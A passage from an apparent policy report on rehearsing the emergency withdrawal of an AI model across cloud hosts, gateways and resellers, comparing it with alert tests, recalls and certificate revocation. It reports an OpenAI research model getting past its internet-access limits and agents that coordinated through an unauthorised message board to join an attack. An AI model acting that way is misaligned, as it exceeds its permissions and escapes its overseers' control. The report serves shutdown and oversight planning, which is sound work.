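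The exchanges wrote these testing duties into their rules in 2022, after the circuit breaker had stopped trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. An industry working group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. An older version was not triggered in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash came at about 2:45 p.m. and the 10% rule ceased to apply at 2:30.

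Testing the halt message could not have exposed this flaw, because the rules did not require one to be sent that afternoon. Regulators found the flaw by studying a real crash, then approved the lower thresholds and later cut-off that apply today. A drill for withdrawing a model has the same limit if it begins with the command already written. It can measure how fast hosts respond, but it doesn't test whether managers would first agree that the situation is bad enough to issue the command.

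### Recalled food and the shop shelf

A recall of packaged food goes through the same supply chain as the food itself. The manufacturer notifies the distributors and retailers it supplied, distributors notify their own customers, and somebody in each shop has to take the product off the shelf.

Companies prepare for product recalls by running mock recalls. Staff choose a batch and use production and shipping records to trace its ingredients and recipients, usually within a time limit. They then compare the amount produced with the amount they can trace. If the factory made 10,000 tins and the records account for 9,400, the company could not recall the other 600. Shops don't normally remove anything during a mock recall, so the exercise tests the company's list of recipients but not whether those recipients would take the product off their shelves.

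The last step gets its test during real recalls, through what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls effectiveness checks. Somebody contacts the businesses that received the product and verifies that they got the notice and acted on it. The recalling company normally makes these checks itself, by visit, telephone or letter. FDA regulations define five levels:

| Level | Share of recipients to contact |
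|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, set case by case |
| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | None |

The depth of a recall, which is chosen separately, determines who counts as a recipient. A recall may stop at wholesalers, or it may extend to shops or to consumers. If it stops at wholesalers, contacting 100% of recipients does not require calling any shops.

The company also sends the FDA regular status reports, which give the number of recipients notified, the number that replied, the number that didn't, the quantity of product accounted for, and the results of the effectiveness checks. A developer could keep almost the same table during a withdrawal. The count of hosts that haven't replied would be especially useful for deciding where to send people next. The FDA can also make its own audit checks, so the company's figures aren't the only evidence.

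Those outside checks found gaps in a recall by ByHeart, an American maker of infant formula. In November 2025 officials linked its powder to an outbreak of infant botulism, a rare illness in which bacteria in a baby's gut produce a paralysing toxin. ByHeart recalled two batches on 8 November and all its formula three days later. Over the following weeks, federal and state inspectors still found recalled tins on sale in well over a hundred shops across the country. In December the FDA sent warning letters to four of the largest retailers, Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons.

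The recall had been national news, so the head offices of these chains had very probably heard of it. The failure seems to have happened inside the companies, somewhere between the people who received the notice and the people who stocked the shelves. Head office staff might well have sincerely told a caller that the formula had been removed, while an inspector visiting a store could still find it on the shelf. A large AI host has the same kind of gap between the employee who answers the developer's message and the machines in each region.

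### Cancelling web certificates in bulk

A web certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine website. A company called a certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. If the authority later finds that it issued a certificate wrongly, it must revoke it by publishing a notice that the certificate is no longer valid. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on rules, sets a deadline of 24 hours for the most serious faults and five days for many others.

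Revocation requires action from two groups that the certificate authority doesn't control. Website owners have to install a replacement certificate in time, or their visitors may see a security warning. Browsers have to receive notice of the revocation and enforce it, which they do unevenly. Chrome, for instance, relies mainly on a Google-compiled list that omits many revoked certificates. An authority can therefore meet its deadline, and have a log to prove it, while some browsers still accept the certificate.

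In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, had to revoke about 83,000 certificates belonging to some 6,800 customers. To check that an applicant controlled a web address, DigiCert sometimes had them publish a random code in the address's technical records. The rules required an underscore before the code, but since 2019 part of DigiCert's software had left it out. This was unlikely to have let an impostor through, but the rules allowed no exception. On 29 July DigiCert gave the customers about a day to replace their certificates.

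Alegeus, which processes payments for health benefits, could not do it in that time. It went to a federal court in Utah, which temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert also granted delays to other customers in exceptional circumstances, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and set a final date of 3 August, four days after the original deadline.

DigiCert had the technical means to revoke every certificate on time, but one customer that depended on the service obtained a court order that stopped it. A company with a hospital system built on a withdrawn AI model could ask for the same kind of order, and the developer would then have to choose between completing the emergency withdrawal and obeying the court. A customer would presumably find it harder to persuade a judge when a government has ordered the withdrawal, as one did in June 2026.

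Since 2025 both the CA/Browser Forum and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, have required certificate authorities to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. The plan must cover, among other things, who decides, how to reach customers and how quickly each stage should go. The test can be a simulation or a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, so the authority doesn't have to revoke any certificates in use. Such a test should reveal an outdated contact list or a missing deputy. But staff must guess how customers will behave, and before July 2024 few would have guessed that a customer would obtain a court order within a day.

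### Where AI hosts differ

All four fields start with a list of who must act. The FCC works from broadcasting licences, exchanges know their member firms, and food companies have sales records. The list for certificates is the best, because certificate authorities enter nearly all of them in searchable public logs. There is no equivalent list of AI hosts. A developer knows the cloud platforms it has contracts with, but a reseller may buy access through one of them without the developer's knowledge. Even the FCC got no report from almost a quarter of the participants on its list in 2017.

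The fields differ in how much of the real command they send during a test. FEMA has once sent the code reserved for presidential alerts nationwide. Exchanges send messages in the real format while the market is closed, and mock recalls and tabletop exercises usually leave out the recipients. People tend to rehearse less of a command when it would do more damage. Withdrawing a popular model breaks customers' software, so it is closer to revoking certificates than to sending a 30-second alert. A developer could adapt FEMA's idea of a test code by withdrawing a harmless stand-in model through the same channels, although this gentler test would again miss some faults.

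Every field also has a way to collect reports, and in three of them failures regularly become public. The FCC publishes its analysis of each test, the FDA posts its warning letters, and certificate authorities that miss a deadline must explain why in a public forum where outsiders can question them. Exchanges receive firms' attestations privately. In June 2026, any AI hosts that reported did so on their own status pages and in their own words. A developer could use its contracts to require hosts to report, without any change in the law.

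Outsiders can check an emergency alert or a formula recall more easily than the withdrawal of an AI model. Anyone with a radio can hear an alert, and any shopper can see whether a recalled tin is still on the shelf. But a refusal from an AI host doesn't necessarily mean that the model has been withdrawn, as the Bedrock fault on the day before the government's order showed, and a reply may come from a substitute model.

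The largest difference concerns spare routes. They make an alert more reliable because a station needs only one of them to work, and the internet feed is probably why the results improved so much in 2023. In a withdrawal, somebody has to close every route. If 96.6% of hosts stopped serving a model, a gateway could send its customers to the other 3.4%, and many of those customers would notice no interruption.

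## Listing every host and who can stop it

There is no public register of AI hosts, so a developer has to compile its own list before it can score a drill. If 43 of the 45 listed hosts stop, staff know which two to follow up with. Without a list, the developer can count only the hosts that reply.

Each host needs an entry clear enough for someone woken in the night to act on. The example below is for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, with names and regions taken from the *Claude Fable 5* page of AWS's Bedrock manual.

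| Field | Entry for Fable 5 on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Host | Amazon Bedrock |
| Model names | `anthropic.claude-fable-5`, and the same name with the prefix `us.` or `global.` |
| Regions | 33 at the main address, one (Northern Virginia) at the newer address, Mantle |
| Who runs the inference | AWS |
| Action that stops it | AWS revokes access for all customers; exact steps to get from AWS |
| Person who can take it at night | AWS's engineer on duty and a deputy, with phone numbers and confirmation that they may act without a manager |
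| Contract clause | The clause in the developer's agreement with AWS, with its deadline |
| Hosts further down | Resale partners, gateways with a Bedrock route, products such as Zendesk's |

Model names and regions are hard to record correctly because the sources disagree. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide from a maker of gateway software, mentions an `eu.` prefix for Fable 5, but AWS's page lists no European version. According to LiteLLM, Bedrock also rejects the plain name with a validation error, although AWS's sample code uses it at the main address. A tester who tried only the plain name on Bedrock might get an error both before and after the withdrawal, and wrongly conclude that the withdrawal had worked.

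Customers also give models their own names. In LiteLLM's gateway software, a company sets up a local name for a model and links it to Anthropic, Bedrock, Google's platform or Microsoft's Azure. The company's programs use only the local name, so an engineer has to check the gateway's settings to find out which host serves the model.

The region that receives a request may not be the one that runs the model. On Bedrock, a request sent from Calgary under the `us.` name can run in Calgary, Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. Entries also become outdated, so each needs a date. Classmethod found Fable 5 active in five Bedrock regions on 1 July, and AWS's page now lists 33, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing.

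Instructions for stopping a model can also go out of date. Companies used to control which models their staff could reach with Bedrock's Model Access page, but AWS has since told them on its security blog to use account policies instead. An administrator following the old instructions would go to the wrong page.

### The developer's own products

A developer's list should include its own products, with a separate entry for each way users can reach them. In January 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI restricted image editing by its chatbot Grok after an outcry over images showing women and children undressed. Users could reach Grok through Musk's social network X and through a separate app and website.

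On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still made pictures without one, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The technology site TechSpot reported that even on X, the restriction stopped free users only when they replied publicly to the Grok account. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in X's app.

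On Wednesday 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the block also applied to paying subscribers. Matthews (2026) pointed out in the Washington Times the next day that the announcement didn't mention the separate Grok website. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, told Wired that he could still make such images on the website. In a later test, a reporter from The Verge got Grok to undress pictures of himself in the app, on X and on the website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

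The reports therefore confirm that the restrictions started on X while the app and the website stayed open. None gives a date for a later restriction on either, so the second half of the sequence is unconfirmed. The reports also don't establish whether xAI overlooked the app and website or chose to leave them unrestricted. And xAI was limiting one function, which is harder to define than withdrawing a whole model. Still, a single entry for "Grok on X" would have covered three access points, and the first restriction closed only one of them.

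### Where to look for hosts

The list can start with contracts, which identify the cloud platforms and the largest customers but usually not the companies those customers supply. For example, according to Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale*, AWS lets approved partners resell Bedrock, including Anthropic's models "subject to certain limitations". These partners are legitimate hosts, but Anthropic may have no contract with them.

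Cloud marketplaces can supply some of the missing names. AWS sells Fable 5 through AWS Marketplace, its online shop for other companies' software. Under *Service Terms for AWS Marketplace Sellers* (AWS, 2026), sellers authorise each reseller through a management portal or a similar system. If Anthropic sells its models on those terms, it already has a list of authorised resellers. That list would omit anyone who resells without permission and any product with the model built in.

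Billing records identify who pays for the model but not what they do with it. A company that buys a million requests a day could be summarising its own documents or selling access to thousands of outside users. The marketplace terms also let a seller use subscriber information only to support and deliver the product and to calculate its own sales figures. A list of companies to contact in an emergency probably counts as support, but the developer's lawyers should settle that beforehand.

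Unusual traffic can expose a reseller missing from the paperwork. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company found three Chinese AI laboratories using Claude's answers to train their own models. The signs included synchronised requests from many accounts, shared payment methods and huge numbers of similar prompts. Resellers may leave some of the same traces, though their ordinary customers send more varied requests, which look less suspicious.

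One account can also serve many users. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways and found that, by default, none gave each customer a separate key with the model's provider. A developer may therefore see all of a gateway's customers as one high-traffic account. On Bedrock, AWS would have to look for such accounts.

Public catalogues are useful because gateways advertise the models they carry. Error messages can reveal a reseller's supplier. After APIYI paused Fable 5, its customers received an error that named Bedrock's software, which suggests that APIYI was buying from AWS. Catalogues help much less with products that don't name the model inside them. Even the companies using these products may not know which model they contain. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that large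 companies don't always know when a supplier's AI functions are being turned on.

### Gateways with more than one route

A gateway's entry has to list every route by which it gets the model. Suppose a gateway can send requests to either Anthropic or AWS Bedrock. If Anthropic stops serving the model at 12:10 and AWS stops at 13:05, the gateway sends requests to Bedrock once Anthropic refuses them, and its customers can keep using the model for another 55 minutes.

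The gateway could cut off its customers sooner by removing the model from its own service. If it did so at 12:20, they would lose access 45 minutes earlier, but direct Bedrock users would keep it until 13:05. A complete withdrawal needs both Anthropic and AWS to act, and the gateway's action is a useful backup. The developer should therefore record separately whether each route has closed.

LLM Gateway's notice about the June suspension named only the Anthropic and Bedrock routes, but its catalogue page, *Claude Fable 5*, also lists one through Microsoft's Azure. The gateway may have added Azure after the model returned. If so, a developer that copied the routes from the June notice would now miss the Azure route.

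### What the contracts require

Anthropic's contract with its own API customers mainly protects Anthropic from the consequences of a withdrawal. The *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend all or part of its services if there is a risk to them or an attack on them, if the customer or its users break certain rules, if the law prohibits the service, if supplying the service would become much more expensive, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

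The government's order in June fits the legal ground. It is less clear what would apply if Anthropic itself decided that a model was too dangerous, without a government order or a customer breach. A risk to the public is not obviously a risk to "the Services". Anthropic's other terms may cover that case, but a developer should check before an emergency.

The same contract lets customers build products for their own users. But its clauses on use and suspension don't require customers to tell those users about a withdrawal, turn off fallbacks to other hosts or confirm that the model is gone. The closest requirement is that customers cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, including how they use the service. Anthropic could perhaps use this requirement to ask who is further down the chain.

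Under AWS's general marketplace terms, a seller may remove a product but must, "if applicable", support existing subscribers for at least 90 days. If it ends a reseller's authorisation, it must keep supporting that reseller's subscribers until their subscriptions expire, unless the two agree otherwise. AWS may remove any listing at any time and for any reason. Anthropic may well have negotiated its own terms. A developer that relied on the general terms alone could remove its model from the marketplace, but AWS would have no deadline for stopping the machines that run it.

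A developer can also have a contract with people whose access it doesn't control. Anthropic (2024) wrote separate terms for customers who use its models through Google Cloud. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, other companies' models on Bedrock may come with the seller's own licence. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what their end users do. That helps to assign blame afterwards, but it doesn't oblige a customer to switch anything off within the hour.

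An emergency clause would set a deadline and require the host to confirm enforcement, take part in drills, and impose the same duties on the companies it supplies. Some businesses already want similar protection for themselves. Bhargava told TechTarget that they are asking AI suppliers for contract terms that work like a kill switch, so they can stop a system they don't control.

### How unauthorised resale works

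Anthropic's terms ban resale without its approval, but a large trade exists, particularly in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of one Beijing office building who said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

The main businesses are called transfer stations. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a chain of specialists behind them. Merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, with help from services that supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up checks. The station pools these accounts, spreads its customers' requests across them and replaces accounts before Anthropic notices them. Customers point their software at the station's server and pay through Chinese payment apps, sometimes as little as a tenth of the official price. Some customers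 buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals.

The name on an account may belong to somebody with no connection to the business using it. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old Indonesian who opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and payment card from a broker. She earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account. If Anthropic tried to contact the host behind it, the company would reach her or nobody.

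*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that academic researchers had used to reach commercial models. Individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them. Eleven used open-source software that makes it easy to pool and resell access. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished. Such services may also not supply the model they advertise, which is a separate problem.

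These resellers depend on the hosts above them, so unless they have downloaded or stolen the weights, they lose the model once Anthropic and every cloud platform have stopped serving it. Anthropic found one reseller network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and it reports that such networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' clouds. If even one cloud is slow to act, a reseller with accounts there can go on selling the model. Measures aimed at particular accounts work even less well, because the network replaces each account that Anthropic bans.

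### Estimating how many hosts are missing

A developer can estimate how many hosts it has missed by compiling two lists independently and counting the hosts that appear on both. One team might work from contracts and bills while another searches public catalogues and code. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

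Suppose that the first list has 40 hosts, the second has 25, and 20 appear on both. Together the teams have found 40 + 25 − 20 = 45 different hosts. The first team found 20 of the second team's 25, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all hosts, its 40 hosts imply a total of 40 / 0.8 = 50. The usual formula gives the same answer:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / hosts on both = 40 × 25 / 20 = 50

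About five hosts are therefore missing from both lists. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists had shared 18 hosts, the estimated total would have been about 56, with 47 on at least one list. If they had shared 22, the estimated total would have been about 45, with 43 on at least one list.

The calculation assumes that a host's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. This assumption fails for real hosts. A large cloud platform is easy to find by any method, while both teams may miss a small reseller with a false name and no website. Suppose there are 30 such resellers besides the 50 hosts in the example, and neither team finds any of them. The numbers in the formula stay the same, so the estimate is still 50 although the true total is 80. If each team found three of the 30, with no overlap, the estimate would rise to 43 × 28 / 20,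 or about 60, which is still 20 too low.

The formula can also give too high a total when the two teams search in different places. The service list compiled by Zhang and colleagues would be a poor second list because it excludes documented channels such as Azure and OpenRouter. It would share almost no hosts with a list drawn from contracts, so the formula would give a total that is far too high, or none at all. Their search method is more useful than their list, and a developer could use it without excluding the official hosts. They looked in the published code of research projects for the addresses of unofficial services, searched GitHub for other projects that used those addresses, and repeated the process until they found no new ones.

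Estimating authorised hosts and unauthorised resellers separately would also help. Authorised hosts can be found through both contracts and public searches. For resellers, a developer could compare code search results with the community catalogues that, according to Qian, rank prominent transfer stations by price and reliability. Both lists would still over-represent prominent stations, since many small ones come and go without entering any catalogue, so the developer should treat the result as a minimum. The teams should also compile their lists in the same week and check whether two names refer to the same host. Otherwise the lists will appear to overlap too little, and the estimate will be too high.

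## Choosing, running and repeating the drill

Once a developer has a dated list of hosts, it can test whether they would stop running the model when told to. Tests can range from an hour's discussion to switching off the real model for every customer. More realistic tests find more faults but disrupt more people's work, so a developer will probably run them less often.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What a pass proves | What stays untested |
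|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through an invented emergency | They know who decides and what to do next | Every command path |
| Contact test | The developer calls each host's emergency contact | Somebody with authority answers and recognises the developer | Whether the host's controls work |
| Withdrawal in one region | One host stops the real model in one place | Its staff can use their controls on live systems | Other regions and other hosts |
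| Withdrawal of a stand-in model everywhere | All hosts stop a harmless model | The command reaches every participating host and takes effect | Heavy traffic, customers' reactions, hosts that never offered the stand-in |
| Brief withdrawal of the real model | All hosts stop the real model, then restore it | The known hosts can stop the model itself | A long outage, and anything that outlasts the drill |

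Discussion exercises are already common. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a larger exercise in which participants, acting as the president's senior security advisers, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises test people's judgement and can settle in advance what staff should do when a technical control fails.

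According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an OpenAI research model got around limits on its internet access in September 2026 and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The automatic stop had a dormant fault, a defect that stays unnoticed until somebody tests or needs the system. Talking through the scenario in advance would not have revealed the defect, but it might have shortened the confusion.

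Hosts should join these discussions, because a developer that rehearses alone has to guess what a host such as AWS would do. Participants at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on AI incidents asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

A contact test by phone removes some of that guesswork. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks security teams whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. A developer could phone each host on a Saturday and ask the engineer who answers to verify the caller, find the model in the host's own systems, describe how to stop it and say whether that needs a manager's approval. This takes a few minutes per host. But an engineer may find the right control and discover only on trying it that they lack permission to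 use it. SANS similarly asks when a team last replaced its passwords and keys "for real rather than on paper".

Switching a model off in one region makes the host's staff use the real controls. The instruction has to specify whether to stop the region's machines or refuse requests that arrive there, because customers who use Fable 5's US name on Bedrock share machines across regions. If AWS stopped the machines in Oregon, requests that arrived there could run in Ohio, and customers might notice nothing. If AWS instead refused requests that arrived in Oregon, customers there would lose access, but the Oregon machines could go on serving people in Virginia. Bedrock's Mantle address would make a cleaner test because it serves Fable 5 from only one region, but withdrawing the model from Mantle would not test the main address.

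In the proposed stand-in design, the developer would release a small, harmless model through its normal channels and ask every host to offer it in the same regions as its main model. Later, the developer would use the emergency procedure to order the hosts to withdraw the stand-in. Few customers would depend on the model, so it could stay off for days, long enough to detect even a very slow host.

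Hosts would have to reserve chips for a stand-in model that hardly anyone wants, and some gateways might not list it. Unauthorised resellers would have little reason to sell it. An engineer may also remove an obscure model without hesitation but want approval before removing one that earns the company millions. And withdrawing a stand-in wouldn't suddenly send many customers to other models, as the June suspension may have sent them to Opus 4.8.

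Only withdrawing the real model can test these things, and it is hard to decide how long to keep it off. A ten-minute outage might be tolerable, but Willison's account kept working for 69 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension in June. At that pace, a ten-minute drill would have ended before the model stopped. The developer could instead restore the model at each host as soon as an outside check confirms that the host has stopped serving it. That shortens the outage for most customers, but the hosts might then never all be off at the same time, and a gateway with routes to two hosts could keep working throughout.

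### Retirements as cheap practice

Hosts often remove old models, so developers can practise on removals that are already planned. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would drop six models from its Copilot assistant on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The change applied to every part of Copilot, from chat to code completion. On that day, a developer could check whether each model disappeared everywhere and how long that took. If a model still answers a week later through a forgotten menu or an old name, an emergency command might miss that route too.

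The notice period makes retirement much easier than an emergency. GitHub gave customers a month and suggested a replacement for each model. AWS promises to keep Fable 5 on Bedrock until at least 9 June 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months in which customers can move to another model. Most customers have presumably left by the final day, so a retirement hardly tests what happens when a heavily used model is suddenly withdrawn. GitHub also warned that administrators at large companies might have to enable the replacement models. They had a month to do so, but in an emergency their staff could lose the old model before anyone had enabled a new one.

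Retirements can also have exceptions. GitHub kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans so they would still have a model from the Sonnet line. A tester with an annual plan would therefore have found the model working after 1 September, even though GitHub had done what it announced. The exception also means that GitHub can remove a model for some customers but not others. In an emergency, somebody has to make sure the command covers every group, including those exempt from the last retirement.

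The largest gap is at the start of the command path. GitHub chose the date and prepared its own removal, so nobody at Anthropic had to reach an engineer at GitHub and persuade them to act. Developers could close part of this gap by agreeing with hosts that they will remove a retiring model when the emergency message arrives, at an unannounced hour in the model's final week. Such a model still has some real customers, and all of them have had notice, so it might be a better stand-in than one the developer built for the drill.

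### Agents and unfinished work

Even if every host stops serving a model, actions the model has already started may continue. An AI agent's model acts through a program called the harness, which connects it to files, accounts and other software. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for AI agents. In the drill, an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything.

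The article adds that organisations must run the drill on agents working as a team, citing a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test and meant them to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so customers' agents may behave very differently. Still, a drill that stopped one agent at a time would not have shown whether the others could continue the stopped agent's work.

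The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments in which agents run. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the agency as saying that these organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model.

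A model withdrawal cuts that link at the host's end. Once the host refuses requests, the agent gets no further decisions from that model. But the harness often runs on the customer's machines and may keep running. It could switch to a backup model, as the agent program Hermes can, or carry out instructions the model has already issued. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it is pending or complete.

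Tsipursky's opinion piece for network operators, *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill that would catch such leftovers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials became invalid, the tasks it had delegated ended and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky does not consider a green light on a dashboard sufficient. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case of the failure he has in mind, in which a military logistics system confirms an order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

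A developer can build the same test into a withdrawal drill by starting an agent at each host beforehand and having it delegate one job and schedule another for later. AWS says Fable 5 can work on tasks for days and delegate to sub-agents, so customers probably have jobs like these running at any moment. A stand-in model would have to be capable enough to run such jobs.

The developer can check only its own test agents this way. Customers have to drill their own agents, which they can do a small group at a time. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, the certificate company, advises them to list all their agents and divide them into groups they can manage with existing cloud controls. On Bedrock, for instance, a company can give each agent workload its own identity and revoke that identity's access.

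### Before the command goes out

Suppose a developer plans to withdraw a stand-in model from all 20 of its hosts, each with one command path. Its staff should write down what counts as a pass before the drill. If they decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to pass a host that took 64 minutes because that is close to an hour.

A pass criterion needs a time limit and a clear starting point. OpenAI published such a figure in November 2026 for Control Room, a new system that stops jobs on its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an identity number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, the job can get no more output. The delay exists because the software briefly stores earlier permissions so that it doesn't have to check every request.

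The 35 seconds exclude the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act. In the September incident, noticing the problem, deciding to act and shutting down manually took hours. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that OpenAI has released no independent results for the figure. Control Room governs OpenAI's own research jobs, so other companies' hosts would need a longer limit.

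The *Eurasia Review* article suggests basing the time limit on the task, since people must be able to stop a system within the time the mission requires. For a withdrawal, the developer would ask how much harm the model could do in each extra hour. In this example, the developer allows 60 minutes from the decision until the last host stops, and counts a host as a failure if nobody can confirm from outside that it has stopped.

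The developer then has to protect critical users. Withdrawing a stand-in shouldn't affect them, but an engineer might remove the wrong model, so the developer should know which hospitals or emergency services use each host and have a number to call. Before a drill with the real model, those users need a substitute that they have already tried. SANS asks security teams whether they could switch to their own computing capacity, without a new purchase, if their model provider refused a request during an incident. A developer could ask a hospital the same question. If the developer still exempts some users from the drill, it should record that part of the command path as untested.

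The host needs a way to verify that the command came from the developer. An attacker who could fake a withdrawal could take a popular model away from millions of people, so a careful engineer will hesitate over an unexpected message. The developer and host can agree on a digital signature, or the host can call the developer back on a number it already has. The drill should use the same check as a real emergency, because a drill that skips it won't reveal problems such as an expired signing key.

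The message should also be clearly labelled as a drill, in a fixed place where the host's staff know to look. Without a label, somebody may alert the press or block the real model as a precaution. But a label can also lead an engineer to delay acting on the message. The developer can reduce that risk by naming the stand-in model, stating that the host must actually withdraw it, and keeping the rest of the message identical to the emergency version.

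How much warning hosts get depends on what the developer wants to learn. Hosts that know the hour will have their best engineer waiting, so an announced drill tests the controls and the software but not the night shift. An unannounced drill also tests the staffing, but the contract must allow for it, and one senior person at each host should know about it in advance in case something goes wrong. The NCSC recommends that organisations try out autonomous agents in office hours before letting them run at night or over the weekend. Drills could follow the same order, starting with an announced one on a weekday morning, with later ones at an undisclosed hour within an agreed month.

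Shortly before sending the command, testers give the stand-in some work at every host. They open a chat, request a very long answer, start the agents described above and submit a batch job, which is a file of requests for the host to process when it has spare capacity. A host may block new requests but still process the batch later.

### From the command to the retest

The developer needs a rule for calling off the drill after the command has gone out. Reasons might include a hospital losing service, a host removing the wrong model or a real emergency starting elsewhere. One named person should have the power to decide, and a default should apply when the facts are unclear. For its most serious monitoring alerts, OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to show conclusively that an alert is false, and otherwise expects them to pause the activity. In a drill, the default would be to abort and restore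 service if staff can't show within ten minutes that a report of harm is false. The developer should log an aborted drill as incomplete, even if it was going well.

An abort also shows whether hosts can reverse a withdrawal quickly, which matters when the drill ends normally too. Restoring a model is easy to get wrong. On 1 July, Classmethod found that Fable 5 worked on Bedrock under one name but failed under another. Testers should repeat their checks in every region and under every name after the hosts switch the stand-in back on. *Gulf News* recommends agreeing beforehand who may approve a restart, since the engineers who know how to disconnect a system may not know how an interruption would affect the business.

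After a real emergency, the command path needs another check before the model is restored. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The agencies want operators to verify that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are mainly for companies that train and evaluate agents, but the same order makes sense for a withdrawn model. A developer that restores a model before repairing a broken command path could not properly withdraw it again.

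Suppose that 17 of the 20 hosts in the example pass. Of the other three, one took 84 minutes because the developer had an old phone number for it. Another confirmed the withdrawal while one of its regions kept answering requests. The third refused new requests on time but processed the batch job overnight. Each fault needs a named person to fix it and a date for the repair. The third may also need a change to the contract if the host thought "withdraw" applied only to new requests.

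The October practices also cover drills and a written report after each incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* mentions a further step, in which operators replay the events of the incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The developer can check repairs after a drill the same way, by repeating the failed test under the same conditions. It would call the new phone number at night, send requests to the forgotten region and submit another batch job. It should also retest any other host whose command path uses the part that changed. The three hosts stay on the list as faulty until these tests pass.

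### How often to repeat the drill

A command path that worked in January may fail in June because an engineer has left, a key has expired or a host has opened a new region. Nobody notices the fault because nobody uses the path. Such faults add up quickly, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that each command path develops dormant faults at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that a path has had no fault by time t after its last test is e^(−λt). If there are N paths and their faults are independent, the chance that all of them still work is e^(−Nλt). It starts at 1 just after a test that repaired everything and falls until the next test, T years later. An emergency could come at any moment in between, so the relevant figure is the average over the whole interval:

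average chance that all paths work = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−Nλt) dt = (1 − e^(−NλT)) / (NλT)

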